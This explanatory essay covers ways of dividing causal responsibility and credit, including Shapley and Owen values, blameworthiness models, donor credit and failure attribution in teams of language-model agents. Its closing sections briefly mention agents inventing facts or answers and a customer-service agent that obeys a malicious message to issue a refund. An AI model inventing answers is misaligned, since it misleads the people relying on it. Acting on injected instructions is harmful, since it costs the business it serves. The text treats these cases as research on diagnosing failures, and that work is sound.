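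Gerstenberg and colleagues tested the formal degree more widely in the voting study. They showed 208 people in the United States the results of votes in committees of three or five. They varied the members' parties, the party behind the policy, the number of votes it needed and how each member voted, creating 170 situations. Each participant saw 17 of them and rated from 0 to 100 how responsible a member was for the policy passing or failing.

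Responsibility ratings rose with pivotality regardless of how many votes the policy needed. But members with the same pivotality got different ratings. When a policy passed, a decisive voter got the highest ratings if their vote alone was enough, and lower ratings if the policy also needed other votes. When a policy failed, a decisive voter got higher ratings if it had needed all five votes and theirs was the only vote against it. The formal degree of responsibility is 1 in all these cases.

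Gerstenberg and colleagues attribute the difference to how unusual a vote was compared with the rest of the committee. They found that people gave more responsibility to members who voted against their own party. For the votes that passed or blocked a policy alone, though, another possible explanation is that people partly divide responsibility among everyone who helped bring about the result. Both explanations predict lower ratings when more members vote the same way, so this comparison can't show whether people would divide the credit for a crossing between the driver and the operator or find a lone contributor more striking.

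## Dividing a joint effect with the Shapley value

Suppose the truck's owner sets aside a fixed bonus for whoever got the truck across. The driver and the operator each score 1, which means that both were necessary but doesn't determine how to split the money. The best-known way to split it is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. We imagine the agents joining one at a time, credit each with what it adds on joining, and average each agent's credit over all possible orders.

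### Averaging over orders

The method needs a *worth function*, v, which gives each coalition a number. To begin with, let a coalition's worth be 1 if the truck crosses when its members do their part and everyone else does nothing, and 0 otherwise.

With one lever, the driver and the operator can join in two orders. Whoever joins second completes the crossing and adds 1, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

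With two levers, there are six orders:

| Order of joining | Who completes the crossing |
|---|---|
| Driver, first operator, second operator | First operator |
| Driver, second operator, first operator | Second operator |
| First operator, driver, second operator | Driver |
| Second operator, driver, first operator | Driver |
| First operator, second operator, driver | Driver |
| Second operator, first operator, driver | Driver |

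The driver completes the crossing in four orders out of six and gets 2/3. Each operator does so in one and gets 1/6.

The general formula groups the orders by who has already joined. For an agent i among n agents:

share of i = sum, over every coalition J without i, of [ |J|! × (n − |J| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(J and i) − v(J) ]

|J| is the number of members of J, and 3! means 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of J come before i, and the second is what i then adds. The driver adds 1 to either operator alone (1/6 of the orders each) and to both together (1/3), which again makes 2/3.

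The result also determines how to divide the interaction terms from the group test. The Shapley value splits each term equally among the members of its group. With two levers, the driver had a term of 1 with each operator, and the three agents together had a term of −1. The driver therefore gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and each operator gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

### The axioms and the Banzhaf index

Only the Shapley value satisfies all four of these conditions:

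- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the worth of all the agents together, minus the worth of the empty coalition.
- *Symmetry*: two agents who add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
- *Null player*: an agent who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- *Additivity*: if we add two worth functions together, such as those for Monday's and Tuesday's crossings, each agent's share is the sum of its two separate shares.

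These four conditions are enough to determine each agent's share. We can write any worth function as a sum of simpler ones, one for each group of agents. Each simpler function equals the group's interaction term when all its members take part, and zero otherwise. Outsiders get nothing by the null player condition, members get equal shares by symmetry, and those shares add up to the interaction term by efficiency. By additivity, an agent's share of the original function is the sum of its shares of the simpler ones. The null player condition is necessary because dividing everything equally among everyone, including the angler on the river bank, satisfies the other three.

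Additivity is the hardest of the four to justify as a principle of fairness. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) instead use axioms that the economist H. Peyton Young published in 1985. Young kept efficiency and symmetry and added strong monotonicity. Under this axiom, if an agent adds at least as much to every coalition in one situation as in another, the agent's share can't be smaller in the first situation than in the second. The Shapley value is also the only method that satisfies these three axioms.

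The *Banzhaf index*, named after the lawyer John Banzhaf, averages what an agent adds over all coalitions of the others instead of over orders. With two levers, the driver adds 1 to three of the four coalitions of operators, and each operator adds 1 to one of the four coalitions of the other agents. The indices are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to 5/4, so the index fails efficiency. Scaling them to add up to 1 gives 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, the same as Braham and van Hees's degrees of causation.

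The Banzhaf index and the Shapley value are both average effects, like those we found by testing one agent at a time. The Banzhaf index is an agent's average effect when each of the others independently acts on half of all days. For the Shapley value, we assume the others act independently with the same probability, then average the agent's effect over all such probabilities from 0 to 1. Neither measure uses data on how often anyone actually acts, so an agent's score doesn't fall because a colleague is unreliable.

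### What the absent agents do

So far, an agent outside the coalition did nothing. Other assumptions give other shares for the same event.

In the standby case, if each member of a coalition repeats what it actually did, the standby never holds a lever, so the driver and the first operator get 1/2 each and the standby gets nothing. If members follow their policies instead, the standby steps in whenever the first operator is absent. The driver then gets 2/3, and the first operator and the standby get 1/6 each, as with two levers.

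We could also assume that absent agents do what they usually do. Suppose that, on a typical day, the driver sets out with probability 0.2 and a single operator holds with probability 0.9. Today both do their part. The pair is worth 1, the driver alone 0.9, the operator alone 0.2 and the empty group 0.18. The driver gets (0.72 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.76, and the operator gets only (0.02 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.06 because the operator usually holds anyway.

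A third possibility is to assume that absent agents do their worst, so that a coalition's worth is what it can guarantee. At the bridge, the worst anyone can do is to do nothing, so the shares stay at 1/2 each. In the odd-heads game, the assumption about absent players changes the shares. Suppose one player shows heads, the other shows tails, and they win. If an absent player shows tails by default, the player who chose heads adds 1 in either order and gets all the credit, while if the default is heads, the player who chose tails gets it all. If absent players do their worst, neither player can guarantee a win alone, so they get 1/2 each.

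### The icy junction

Mu and Najib combine a worst-case worth function with probabilities. In their snowy junction example, braking fails with probability 0.2 for the westbound car and 0.6 for the northbound one. Suppose neither car brakes and they crash. A coalition's worth is the probability of a crash if its members act as they did and everyone else brakes, the action that makes a crash least likely.

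| Coalition | What happens | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Both cars | Neither brakes | 1 |
| Westbound only | The northbound car brakes | 0.6 |
| Northbound only | The westbound car brakes | 0.2 |
| Nobody | Both brake | 0.12 |

If the westbound car joins first, it adds 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48. If it joins second, it adds 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Its share is the average, 0.64. The northbound car adds 0.08 if it joins first and 0.4 if it joins second, so its share is 0.24. The shares sum to 0.88, which Mu and Najib call the attributable value. The other 0.12 is the risk that would have remained even if both cars had braked, and it is assigned to neither car. If both had braked and crashed anyway, both shares would be 0.

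The westbound car gets more because its braking would have helped more. Mu and Najib also wanted a car to bear more responsibility if it could have stopped for certain, and the formula gives this result. If the northbound car's brakes never failed, its share would rise to 0.6 and the westbound car's would fall to 0.4.

If the northbound car's brakes had never worked, its share would be 0, since braking would have changed nothing. This is awkward because an owner who lets the brakes wear out lowers the car's responsibility for a crash, unless the model also includes the decision not to repair them.

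The worst-case assumption suits unwelcome outcomes, because the "worst" behaviour is then what we would have wanted from the other driver. Reversing it for outcomes that people want, as Mu and Najib suggest, would leave no credit to share. At the bridge, we would assume that absent agents always do their part, so every coalition would have a worth of 1, and the driver and the operator would both get 0. In general, the agents can't do better than the best possible outcome, so the total they share can't be positive. The reversed rule measures how far people fell short of that outcome. To credit them for a success, we would have to keep the worst-case assumption.

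Efficiency, symmetry and the null player condition carry over from the Shapley value. Responsibility can fall when we widen an avoidable outcome to include more possibilities, although Mu and Najib claim it can't. Suppose a van will certainly be late if it turns left, but if it turns right it will be on time and will splash a pedestrian with probability 0.9. A driver who turns left has a responsibility of 1 for being late, but only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for "being late or splashing someone", because turning right would probably have led to that outcome too.

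### Agents who want to avoid responsibility

Mu and Najib then ask how the cars would behave if each car's utility were its expected payoff minus its share of responsibility multiplied by a weight. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Their general result is that, when the outcome is reaching or avoiding some state, a computer can find an equilibrium using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

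In the example, the westbound car gains 3 by braking and 2 by not braking, while the northbound car gains 1 by braking and 3 by not braking. A crash reduces the westbound car's payoff by 3 and the northbound car's by 1. Mu and Najib report that, with a weight of 10, there is an equilibrium in which the westbound car brakes with probability 0.42 and the northbound car with probability 0.625. These probabilities don't fit the shares above. The formulas behind them give the two cars a worth of 0 when neither brakes, but the correct worth is 1, as in the earlier example.

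The result is simpler with the earlier worths and the same payoffs. The westbound car always brakes, because this raises its payoff and lowers both the risk of a crash and its responsibility. The northbound car then gains 2 by not braking. This raises the probability of a crash from 0.12 to 0.2, which adds 0.08 to its expected damage and gives it a responsibility of 0.08. At a weight of 10, the expected damage and the penalty for responsibility total 0.88, which is less than the gain of 2, so it doesn't brake. It would brake only if the weight were above 24. A penalty for responsibility can change behaviour, but in this example it has to be large, because the westbound car's braking has already removed most of the danger.

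### Blame for failing to coordinate

Friedenberg and Halpern start with a case in which no individual seems to be to blame. A hundred fishermen live by a lake, and all the fish will die if at least ten of them overfish. Each is almost sure that at least ten others will, so each overfishes too, and the fish die.

Their starting point is a definition for individuals from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. An agent's blameworthiness compares what it did with an alternative:

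blameworthiness = (how much less likely the alternative makes the outcome) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

We take the alternative that gives the highest result. If that alternative has a lower cost, the extra cost counts as 0. A larger N makes costs matter less. Costs matter because we don't usually blame someone who could have saved a stranger only by dying. Each fisherman believes that holding back would hardly change the fate of the fish, so each has a blameworthiness close to 0. We can't call these beliefs unreasonable, because they were correct.

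Friedenberg and Halpern apply the same formula to groups. The alternative is now any situation the group could have brought about by coordinating, and its cost includes the effort of coordinating. If no two fishermen speak the same language, coordinating takes so much effort that even the whole group has little blame. Suppose instead that their best option was to agree on a system of fines, which would have cut the probability of losing the fish from 0.95 to 0.15 at an extra cost of 25, with N = 100. The group's blameworthiness is then 0.8 × 75/100 = 0.6.

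The Shapley value then divides the group's blame among its members, using each coalition's blameworthiness as its worth. If the hundred fishermen are interchangeable, each gets 0.006. The shares add up to the group's 0.6 and no longer depend on each man's belief that his catch makes no difference.

A committee vote shows how an agent's options affect her blameworthiness. A bill needs four of seven votes and fails because five members vote no. One of the five believes that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believes that n members applying pressure could have raised everyone's chance by 5n percentage points at a cost of 100n, and that changing her own vote would have cost another 2,000. The committee's blameworthiness is about 0.390 and hers is 0.073. If changing her vote had cost only 500, her blameworthiness would rise to 0.120 and the committee's would stay the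 same.

If she thinks that pressure would have raised the chances by only 3n points, the committee's blame falls to 0.317, but hers rises slightly to 0.079, because her own vote mattered more if the group could have done less. Even a member who voted yes gets 0.022, because she could have put pressure on the others.

The shares add up to the group's total only if we calculate them all from the same beliefs and costs. If we judge each member by her own, as Friedenberg and Halpern do in this example, the sum has no clear meaning. The cost of coordinating is also hard to estimate, and the fishermen's blame can be almost anything from 0 to 1 depending on the estimate.

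### Credit for donors

Charities and donors report how much good they have done, but several of them are often necessary for the same result. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, have therefore argued about how to divide the credit.

Nuño Sempere's essay *Shapley values* argues against the usual use of the difference measure for impact. Suppose that saving a life takes a charity, a researcher who recommends it, a writer who makes it popular and a donor, and that each spends $5,000. By the difference measure, each can claim to have saved a life for $5,000, but saving another life in the same way would cost $20,000. The Shapley value credits each with a quarter of a life, which gives the correct cost of $20,000 per life. The difference measure can also give too little credit. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, so each made a difference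 of 0 because the other would have invented it anyway. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit.

Sempere also considers an organisation with one vacancy and two equally qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. This has the same structure as the driver and the two operators, and the organisation gets 2/3 of the value of the work. With n applicants, it gets n/(n + 1).

The shares depend on how we count agents, a weakness that Sempere himself points out. In one example, an Indian state spends $60 million and vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity then spends $100,000 on reminders that bring in another 500,000. If we count the state as one agent, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations, at $0.40 each. If we count it as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's credit for the same work drops to about 45,000 vaccinations, at $2.20 each. Treating each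 action as a separate player has a similar effect. A variant called the Owen value is meant to limit this effect by fixing groups in advance.

Defenders of the difference measure reply that it doesn't need fixing. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) disagrees with the philosopher Leif Wenar, who asked whether a donor can claim all the credit for saving a boy from malaria when the boy's mother also chose to use the bed net. According to the post, the donor and the mother can both have saved one whole life. This is right, for the reason Wensink and colleagues gave about the lights in a home. It causes a problem only when someone adds the figures together, for instance to report what a whole movement has achieved.

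The post also objects that shares depend on irrelevant facts. If you pay $100 for a person to deliver a life-saving medicine, you share the credit, but if you pay for a robot to deliver it, you get all the credit. At the bridge, replacing the operator with a relay would raise the driver's share from 1/2 to 1. This is a strong objection to using shares to choose between the person and the robot. It is much weaker if we are dividing a bonus, because nobody owes the relay money.

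A reader's comment under the post suggests a compromise in which we should choose by the difference our action would make, and use shares afterwards to divide the credit. On this view, Wenar was asking how to assign credit, while the difference measure is a rule for making decisions.

### A project that needs two funders

An example from Sempere's essay tests this compromise. Alice and Bob each have $1,000. A joint project costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good. Each of them could instead fund a separate project that costs $1,000 and produces 10 units. Suppose money given to the joint project is wasted if the other donor stays out.

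| | Bob funds the joint project | Bob funds his own |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice funds the joint project** | 15 | 10 |
| **Alice funds her own** | 10 | 20 |

If both donors join the project, each makes a difference of 15 units, compared with 10 if each acts alone. Sempere concludes that donors who maximise the difference they make will choose the joint project and produce 15 units in total instead of 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each if they join and 10 each if they don't, so maximising Shapley values favours acting alone, which produces more.

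But Alice has to decide based on what Bob will do. If he has already committed his money to the joint project, joining raises the total from 10 to 15, so she should join. Comparing her shares of 7.5 and 10 would lead her to stay out, and 5 units would be lost. If Bob will copy whatever she does, she is choosing between totals of 15 and 20 and should stay out. If she thinks he will join with probability p whatever she does, the expected total is 10 + 5p if she joins and 20 − 10p if she stays out, so she should join only if p is above 2/3. In each case, she can choose correctly by looking at the difference her choice makes to the total, provided she counts Bob's response.

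Derek Parfit's rescue missions, which the magazine Philosophy Now presents as a quiz, support the same conclusion. In one, four rescuers can save a hundred people, and all four are necessary. If you don't join, you can save fifty others by yourself. An equal share of the rescue is only 25 lives, but if the other three are going anyway, fifty fewer people are saved if you stay away. In the other, four rescuers are enough and you would be the fifth. Your share is 20 lives, but joining saves nobody extra, so you should go elsewhere if you can save even one person there.

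In the mission that needs all four people, the Shapley value can avoid the error if the worth function includes what you could do elsewhere. You alone are then worth 50, the other three are worth nothing without you, and all four together are worth 100. Your share is 100 if you join last and 50 otherwise, which averages 62.5. Joining therefore looks better than the 50 you could produce elsewhere. No similar change to the worth function makes 20 the right number for the fifth rescuer to use in deciding what to do.

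Sempere's complaint still holds in one case. If Alice and Bob both plan to join and can't talk to each other, neither can do better by being the only one to leave, so they stay at 15 when they could have had 20. The 2026 post is right that each makes the correct choice given what the other does, but they have to compare their joint options, as in the group test, to see that a different pair of choices would be better. The compromise therefore holds for a single donor's decision, with the addition that donors who can coordinate should choose their actions together.

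### Whether the shares describe the causes

Some critics reject efficiency. Friedenberg and Halpern discuss the philosopher David Cooper, who compared a group's responsibility to the taste of a stew. The taste comes from how the ingredients combine, so no ingredient has its own portion of it. Efficiency also makes an agent's share depend on who else was there. If a marksman fires a fatal shot alone, his share of the death is 1. If a colleague fires an equally fatal shot at the same moment, the first marksman's share falls to 1/2, although his action and the outcome are the same.

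The legal rule of joint and several liability combines both ideas. The victim can recover the full damages from any one wrongdoer, who can then try to recover part of the money from the others.

The driver and the operator get 1/2 each because the symmetry axiom requires it, not because we have discovered that each did half of the causing. The shares would be the same if the operator stood in a storm for three minutes while the driver only released a brake, or if the driver produced the crossing in Hall's sense while the operator only stopped something from preventing it. A rule that gave the driver 0.9 of every joint term would also satisfy efficiency, additivity and the null player condition, and no experiment on the bridge could show that it was wrong.

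The best reply is that symmetry rightly requires anyone who wants to give the driver more to name a relevant difference, such as effort, risk or skill. They can then build that difference into the worth function or pay for it separately. Without such a difference, an unequal split would be arbitrary. This seems to me a good defence of equal shares as a fair way to divide a bonus, but not as a measurement of causal influence.

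We can calculate how much of a result depends on this convention, and the answer varies from case to case. Suppose we still credit agents with what they add on joining, but allow any weighting of the orders. At the icy junction, the westbound car's share is then between 0.48 and 0.8, and the northbound car's is between 0.08 and 0.4, so the westbound car gets more under every weighting. At the bridge with one lever, the driver's share can be anything from 0 to 1.

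## Counting contributions when cooperation lasts many steps

The driver and the operator got equal Shapley values because we treated each person as one player. If we treat their four actions as the players instead, each action gets 1/4, so the driver's total is 1/4 and the operator's is 3/4, as with Braham and van Hees's degrees of causation. For a crossing of k minutes, the totals are 1/(k + 1) and k/(k + 1), so the driver gets 1/11 for a ten-minute crossing.

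If each agent is one player, each gets 1/2 of the credit, however long the crossing takes. But then we can't calculate what a single minute contributed, because the model no longer divides the operator's work into minutes.

### The Owen value

In 1977, the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed a way to keep the actions as players without letting their number determine the split. We sort the players into groups, here one for each agent. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes the calculation in two steps. Each group first receives a Shapley value as if it were a single player, then divides that amount among its members, again by the Shapley value. The driver's one action gets 1/2, and the operator's three minutes get 1/2 together, or 1/6 each.

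We can check this by counting orders. Four actions can join in 24 orders, but the Owen value uses only those in which the members of a group join one right after another. That leaves 12, with the drive either first or last. The drive completes the crossing in six of them and each minute of holding in two, so their shares are again 1/2 and 1/6.

Dividing a group's amount requires a worth for each part of the group. *New results on egalitarian values for games with a priori unions* (2024) defines this worth as the Shapley value the part would receive if it replaced its whole group while the other groups stayed complete. If the operator offered only two of the three minutes, the truck would not cross, so those two minutes are worth 0. All three minutes together are worth 1/2.

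The Owen value keeps efficiency, additivity and the null player condition but weakens symmetry. Driving and one minute of holding add the same amount to every coalition, yet driving gets 1/2 and the minute of holding gets 1/6. The Owen value guarantees equal shares only to interchangeable members of the same group, and equal totals to interchangeable groups.

The choice of groups matters as much as the choice of players. With two levers and no groups, the driver gets 2/3 and each operator gets 1/6. If we group the operators because they work for the same station, the driver gets 1/2 and each operator gets 1/4. Grouping raises the combined share of the two operators, who could replace each other, but lowers that of the three necessary minutes.

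If the first operator works for the driver's company instead, the driver gets 3/4, the first operator 1/4 and the second nothing. The company doesn't need the second operator, although the driver could have crossed with that operator's help instead of the first's. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) points out that Owen's model leaves out alliances with only some members of another group. Grouping each agent's own actions avoids this problem, since nobody can ally with the operator's second minute alone.

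### Longer holding and finer time steps

If an operator holds a lever for three minutes, describing that time as 180 seconds shouldn't raise the operator's share. Holding the lever for ten minutes instead is a different task. Counting actions doesn't distinguish between these changes, since it raises the share in both cases. Counting agents, or grouping their actions, doesn't distinguish between them either, since the share stays the same.

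To tell them apart, we can keep the agents as players and assume that absent agents do what they usually do. Suppose again that the driver sets out with probability 0.2 and the operator holds in any one minute with probability 0.9. Today both do their part. For a one-minute crossing, the driver's share was 0.76 and the operator's was 0.06. For a three-minute crossing, the operator's usual chance of holding throughout is 0.729, so the operator's share rises to (1 − 0.729) × 1.2 / 2, or about 0.16, and the driver's falls to about 0.69. For a ten-minute crossing, the operator's share is about 0.39.

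Dividing the three minutes into seconds doesn't change the result. A chance of 0.9 per minute is about 0.998 per second, and the 180 per-second chances still multiply to 0.729. Holding for longer counts for more here because it is less likely to happen by default, which seems a better reason than the number of variables in the model.

Finer steps are still useful when something changes during the crossing. Suppose that in the second minute a boat captain offers the operator money to open the span, and operators accept such offers half the time. The usual chance of holding throughout falls to 0.9 × 0.45 × 0.9, or about 0.36, and the share of an operator who refuses rises to about 0.38. A model with a single variable for holding could include the final figure but couldn't show which decision was responsible for it.

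We also need separate steps when one person takes over from another. If one operator holds for the first minute and a colleague holds for the remaining two minutes, three people are necessary. With worths of 1 and 0 again, each gets 1/3, even though the colleague held for twice as long as the first operator.

The operator had three chances to stop the truck and the driver had only one, but this doesn't justify giving the operator three times the credit, as the original 3/4 does. Although the extra chances made the operator's veto last longer, three vetoes over the same crossing stop it no more thoroughly than one.

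### Responsibility scores for agents who act repeatedly

Scores that don't have to add up to 1 can also depend on how many steps an agent takes. In their 2022 paper, Triantafyllou and colleagues discuss an older score that extends Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility from actions to agents. For each cause that includes one of the agent's actions, we calculate

m / k

where m is the number of the agent's actions in the cause and k is the number of actions in the cause and its contingency together. The agent's score is the highest such ratio.

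This has the odd result that the assassin with two chances to poison the water gets a lower responsibility score for the same death if he was more determined to cause it. If his policy was to poison the water only at the first chance, that action is the whole cause and his score is 1/1 = 1. If he would have tried again at the second chance, the contingency must also rule out the second attempt, so his score is 1/2.

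Triantafyllou and colleagues remove this advantage by not counting the agent's own actions in the contingency toward k. The assassin then scores 1 under either policy. If a second assassin would have stepped in, that person's action still counts toward k, so the first assassin scores 1/2.

They also replace the highest ratio with a weighted average over all pairs of causes and contingencies:

score = sum of (weight × m / k) ÷ sum of weights

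The new formula is meant to give a higher score to an agent who takes part in more causes, because this is evidence of power over the outcome. In the bridge example, this brings back the problem with counting actions. The drive is one cause, and each of the three minutes of holding is another. The older score gives both agents 1, but the new formula with equal weights gives the driver 1/4 and the operator 3/4. Giving each minute a third of the drive's weight makes the scores equal at 1/2, but the formula only allows these weights and doesn't require them.

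They tested the definitions on a card game between two teams of two. Each player starts with cards numbered from 1 to N. In each of N rounds, a prize card turns up and all four players reveal a card at once. The team with the higher total wins the prize's value in points, and the played cards leave the game. The two agents under study formed one team and followed fixed rules, such as matching the prize when possible. Their opponents chose partly at random. For each N from 4 to 8, the researchers took 50 games that the agents lost or drew and searched for changes to the agents' card choices that would have won the game.

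Even a very simple game had many causes. The five prizes appeared in the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, everyone matched each prize, and the score was 0–0. The search found 19 combinations of a cause, an alternative play and a contingency. The first agent could have won by opening with either of two other cards, and the second agent with any of three. Counting only distinct causes assigned most of the responsibility to the first agent. Including alternative cards and contingencies in the count shifted responsibility towards the second.

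In at least half of the games where the team played 12 cards, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition wrongly included at least two of those cards in causes, and the but-for definition wrongly included at least three. Correcting such errors changed the two agents' scores by a combined total of up to 50% to 112% in any game, depending on the scoring method, but the change in a typical game may be much smaller. "Wrongly" here means contrary to conditions that Triantafyllou and colleagues themselves propose, so the experiment shows that the choice of definition can matter a great deal, but not which definition is right. Their search tried every alternative and assumed full knowledge of the agents' policies, which would be difficult in a larger system.

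### States as players

Software engineers often describe a program as a *transition system*, a set of states with the possible moves between them. In *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety*, Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025) treat the states as the players and ask how responsible each one is for a particular run that broke a requirement.

A group of states has worth 1 if it can guarantee that the requirement is met, and 0 if it can't. In testing this, the other states on the run are fixed to the moves they actually made, a step called engraving, while the states in the group may choose any of their possible moves. Each state's responsibility is then its Shapley value.

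Suppose no truck is allowed to reach the far side. The run passes through one state where the driver decides and three where the operator decides. Freeing any one of these states would be enough to stop the truck, so each gets 1/4, and the operator's three get 3/4 in total. If the model has a single state for the whole crossing, the driver and the operator get 1/2 each. Earlier work in this line of research grouped states into components or actors, and grouping the operator's three states into one player would also give 1/2 each.

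The result can also depend on states that the run never reached. The optimistic version assumes that these states help to meet the requirement, while the pessimistic version assumes that they work against it unless they belong to the group. Suppose that, if the driver had stayed at home, a depot could have sent another truck by a different road. In the optimistic version the depot doesn't send one, so the four shares stay at 1/4. In the pessimistic version, freeing the driver's state is enough only if we also free the depot's. The driver and the depot then get 1/20 each, and each minute of holding gets 3/10. The depot is responsible even though it never had to decide anything. Baier and colleagues prove that this can't happen in the optimistic version, where only states on the run can have responsibility.

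They prefer the Shapley value to a score like Chockler and Halpern's, which ranks a state that is decisive for one group of three above a state that is decisive for hundreds of groups of four. The drawback is that Shapley values take a lot of computation. For large models with few responsible states, their method of gradually narrowing down which states matter can be several orders of magnitude faster.

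### Finding the faulty step in a team of language models

Developers face the same choice between agents and steps when a team of language-model agents fails. One agent might plan the work, another search the web and a third write the answer. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small error, such as an invented fact, can spread through later rounds, making its origin hard to trace.

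*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for this problem with records of 184 failed runs, 126 from automatically generated teams and 58 from hand-built ones. People labelled each record with the responsible agent and the decisive error. The decisive error is defined by a but-for test on one step at a time, as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

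*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods on the benchmark. The paper's own method combines Shapley values for agents with a statistical search for causal links between steps.

| Method | Correct agent: generated / hand-built teams | Correct step: generated / hand-built teams |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% / 12.0% | 19.1% / 4.2% |
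| Model reads the whole record at once | 54.3% / 55.2% | 12.5% / 5.3% |
| Model reads one step at a time | 35.2% / 34.5% | 25.5% / 7.0% |
| Model halves the record repeatedly | 44.1% / 51.7% | 24.0% / 6.9% |
| Shapley values and causal search | 48.5% / 56.8% | 36.2% / 18.2% |

Finding the agent is much easier than finding the step. A model that reads the whole record at once has the context to compare agents, but on the generated teams it found the step less often than random guessing did. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* attributes this kind of difference to models' trouble retrieving details from long texts. The table shows that reading the whole record was better at finding the agent in generated teams than Ma and colleagues' method, which they claim is best on every measure.

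*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports higher step accuracy. Its method draws a graph of how the steps depend on one another and asks a language model what would have happened if particular steps had been correct. Averaged over six models, it found the labelled step in 44.79% of the generated records and 20.69% of the hand-built ones, compared with 32.28% and 16.67% for the best earlier method. The hand-built records are much longer, averaging 51.6 steps compared with 8.7. The six models all date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

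When a failure needs two corrections, no single error is decisive, so Wang and colleagues choose the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. In one record, a web-searching agent returned incomplete definitions, a coordinator passed them on without checking, and an assistant invented an answer from them. The method selects the assistant's step because correcting it seemed to help most. This may be useful to a developer who can fix only one thing, but it assigns no credit or blame to the other two agents. The method doesn't rerun the team with the corrected step, so the only evidence about what would have happened is the language model's prediction.

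All of these accuracy figures measure agreement with people's labels. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which presents another benchmark, three experienced annotators' agreement before discussion was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They then discussed the cases until they were unanimous, but this doesn't test whether the chosen step caused the failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several plausible causes and that benchmarks should accept more than one. If so, some answers counted as mistakes in the table may be reasonable.

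Ma and colleagues ran one test that goes beyond labels. For 50 failed runs, a language model used their diagnosis to rewrite the faulty step, and the run continued from there. The success rate was 37.8%, compared with 15.4% without a repair and 18.3% with a random repair. This is good evidence that the diagnoses help with repairs, though a capable model might also make a run succeed by improving a step that was not the original cause.

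### Replaying a run with one step changed

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tests a step by rerunning the agent. The method keeps the earlier steps unchanged, lets the agent choose the step again, and continues to the end many times. The step's effect is the difference in how often the run fails.

Changing one step may change everything after it, because the agent responds to a different history and each new response involves chance. This can make an irrelevant step look important. Suppose that, before setting out, the driver sounds a horn that affects nothing. The driver sets out half the time, and the operator holds each minute with probability 0.9. If we replay from the horn, we also redraw the drive and all three minutes of holding, so the probability of a crossing falls from 1 to about 0.36, the same as if we replay from the drive.

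Shah chooses the latest step that still has a statistically clear effect. This works well for his example of a customer-service agent that reads a malicious message, decides to give a refund and then issues it, because the decision is the last point at which a new choice could prevent the refund. At the bridge, the rule always selects the last minute of holding, because redrawing that minute still lowers the probability of a crossing to 0.9. But when someone has to keep a mechanism working, the last step at which they could stop is no more of a cause than the earlier ones.

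For steps that cause a failure only together, Shah estimates Shapley values. A coalition is a set of steps kept as they were, and its worth is the probability of failure when the agent redraws all the others. Shah tested this on an artificial three-step model in which the run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The figures imply that each of these goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn. If the other step is kept bad, each has an effect of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and adding the two effects would double count. If the other step is redrawn, each has an effect of only 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21. The Shapley value is the average of 0.7 and 0.21, or 0.455. Repeated runs gave estimates of 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps and about 0 for the irrelevant one.

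This is a check against a known cause, but the model is tiny and contains no language model. Shah also leaves out tools with real side effects, because an action such as a payment can't be undone and replayed.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, look for every minimal set of messages whose correction makes the team succeed. These sets are like the groups in the two-lever case, the driver alone or the two operators together. A ranking of individual steps can't show which corrections are alternatives and which have to be made together.

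Li and colleagues planted known faults in 90 artificial workflows, a third of which needed two repairs together. Their method found the full answer in all 90, with an average of 25.3 replays, compared with 56.3 for an exhaustive search. Changing one message at a time missed every case that needed two repairs. Choosing the two steps with the highest Shapley values succeeded in all of those cases, but it always returned a pair, so it gave the full answer in only a third of the 90 workflows. It also needed about 3,285 replays per workflow.

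They repeated the test on 24 arithmetic tasks with four real language-model agents, corrupting the numbers that one or both of two solvers sent. The method was right every time, while a model that only read the record never found a joint repair. But the method needs a correct version of each message and an accurate map of which messages influenced which. When the researchers hid 10% of the links in the artificial workflows, the share of full answers fell from 100% to 55.2%. The method also tests two messages together only if they come from different agents and neither influenced the other, so it would never test the driver together with an operator who responds to the truck.

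*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes one larger set of known causes, Who&When Pro, a successor to the first benchmark that has 12,326 labels. Who&When Pro's creators replayed runs up to a chosen point and inserted a single error, so they know which error they added. However, a benchmark built this way can't show whether a method recognises failures with joint causes.

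Pakhomov and Nijkamp also question whether replays really start from the same situation. They found no reported measurement of this for any method's own comparison. In their test, they saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state and continued with a fixed script. The restored run differed from the original for 9 of the 24 states when the tool failure rate was 5%, and for 20 of them when it was 20%. Copies restored from the same saved state always matched each other, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem.

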